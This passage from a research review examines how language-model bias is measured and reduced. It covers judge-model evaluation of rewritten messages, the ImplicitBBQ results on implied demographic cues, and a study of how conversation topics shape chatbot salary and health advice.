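Part of the reason may be that the index is a sum. A message with an agency score of 1.0 and a certainty score of 0.2 has the same index as one with the two scores reversed, but a reader could find them quite different. The index also leaves out warmth, and the messages for women used warmer words than those for men. Reward Expectation Matching has a similar weakness, since two sets of answers can earn the same average reward for different reasons.

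Islam then selected rewrites using the four ratings. Qwen proposed an edit to each message in a pair, and a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the edited messages. Islam accepted a rewrite only if it reduced the average difference in DeepSeek's ratings, widened the persuasion gap by no more than 0.10, and stayed close to the original in wording and length. Pairs with no acceptable rewrite kept their original text and still counted in the results.

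DeepSeek's ratings had to improve for an edit to be accepted, so Gemma's ratings are the more useful test. Gemma's ratings clearly improved for age when the rule was always to edit the message with the lower persuasion index. For gender, its direct rating of the overall difference improved, but its average over the four ratings did not change significantly. A more flexible rule, which could edit either message, reduced the four-rating average by 0.022 for gender and 0.026 for age. More than half of its advantage over the first rule came from editing more pairs rather than from choosing the better message to edit.

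These changes are tiny on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice them. Replacing Gemma with Olmo as the evaluator moved some average ratings by as much as 0.78, many times the effect of the rewriting. The two evaluators gave the same score to between 25% and 69% of items, depending on the rating. Yet every comparison between the flexible rule and the original rule came out in the same direction with both evaluators, because an evaluator that rates everything higher does so for both rules. This supports the Meta study's practice of comparing methods under the same judges, and it is a reason not to read much into a judge score of 70 or 90 on its own.

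The rewriting may also have changed the meaning of some text. Under the flexible rule, automatic checks flagged a possible change in 24.1% of all gender pairs and 23.0% of age contrasts. One accepted rewrite changed both the age group a message addressed and what it recommended. In a test with one human annotator and 160 pairs, correlations between the human and model ratings were only 0.21 to 0.35.

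By this standard, some training results in earlier sections are weak. Prabhune and colleagues trained a model to reduce an entropy gap and then reported the same gap as their measure of success. Demir and colleagues did better by using separate models as judges, although they chose the correction strength α partly based on the judges' scores. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because they chose from just three values.

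### Cues that word swaps leave out

The Meta training pairs state the person's race or gender outright, and the swap function doesn't change names, dialect or conversation topics. A model could learn to ignore "I'm a Black person" and still react to other signs of who is asking. Demir and colleagues did test BBQ with names, and the trained models again looked less biased than the starting model, but their DiscrimEval figures cover only explicit descriptions. This gap is significant because the work on causal rewards described in the last section found much larger effects on DiscrimEval when scenarios only implied the attribute.

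Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, show how differently a model can treat the two kinds of cue. They rewrote BBQ questions so that a characteristic signals the group. "The old man" becomes "Person A", for example, and the prompt adds that Person A has wrinkles. Annotators named the group they associated with each of 140 candidate cues, and the researchers kept the 60 on which they substantially agreed. They then tested eight open-weight models and three closed ones on ambiguous questions:

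| | Bias score, group stated | Bias score, group implied | Accuracy, group stated | Accuracy, group implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

When irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, replaced the cues, the open-weight models correctly declined to guess at least 93% of the time, so the change in format doesn't explain the result. The closed models guessed more often when the group was implied, but their guesses showed little or no extra stereotyping. Among the open-weight models, bias was highest for caste (0.60) and lowest for gender. Showing them five worked examples cut their average bias from 0.31 to 0.06, though bias for caste was still 0.23.

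The size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary questions. Mentioning wrinkles just before asking who forgets things seems to invite a stereotyped answer in a way that mentioning a blue pen doesn't. ImplicitBBQ is also a multiple-choice test, so its results may not apply to open-ended advice. It doesn't cover race, because annotators didn't agree enough on any of the proposed racial cues. Barnhart and colleagues offer some evidence on race, having found that alignment training hardly changed a model's associations with African American English.

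Real conversations give a less dramatic picture. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 English chatbot conversations, along with what the users had reported about themselves. The researchers added a new question to the end of each conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor, and recorded three models' answers.

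Differences in average answers between many demographic groups were statistically significant but small. Where the gap was significant, the salaries suggested to the two furthest-apart groups differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. On yes-or-no questions, those groups got different answers to at most about 2.5 questions in 50. Individual conversations could shift the suggested salary by as much as $20,000. The models also seemed poor at inferring users' characteristics. Even Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency.

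The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than demographics did. Talk of luxury travel led to higher salary suggestions, and talk of budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. The researchers also compared the average difference between two users' salary suggestions from Gemma 3 12B:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
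| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180, while changing the group adds between $3 and $14. Most of the variation remains even when topic and group both match, perhaps because the topic categories in this dataset are broad.

Groups can still receive different answers because they talk about different topics. Younger users discussed job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary suggestions. But adding topics to the statistical model reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by only about 14%, so topics don't explain all of the group differences. The answers were also single words or numbers, and longer advice might not vary in the same way.

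A counterfactual pair that changes only "man" to "woman" would miss an effect like this, just as it missed the career breaks in the pension example. Developers could instead build pairs from two different conversations that end in the same question. Response Matching would work on these pairs without a swap function, and so would Transformed Reward Expectation Matching if the answers didn't refer back to the earlier conversation. Labelling the pairs would be harder. Someone who has just described a tight budget may need different savings advice from someone planning a luxury holiday, but a tight budget is a poor reason to advise them to ask for a lower salary.
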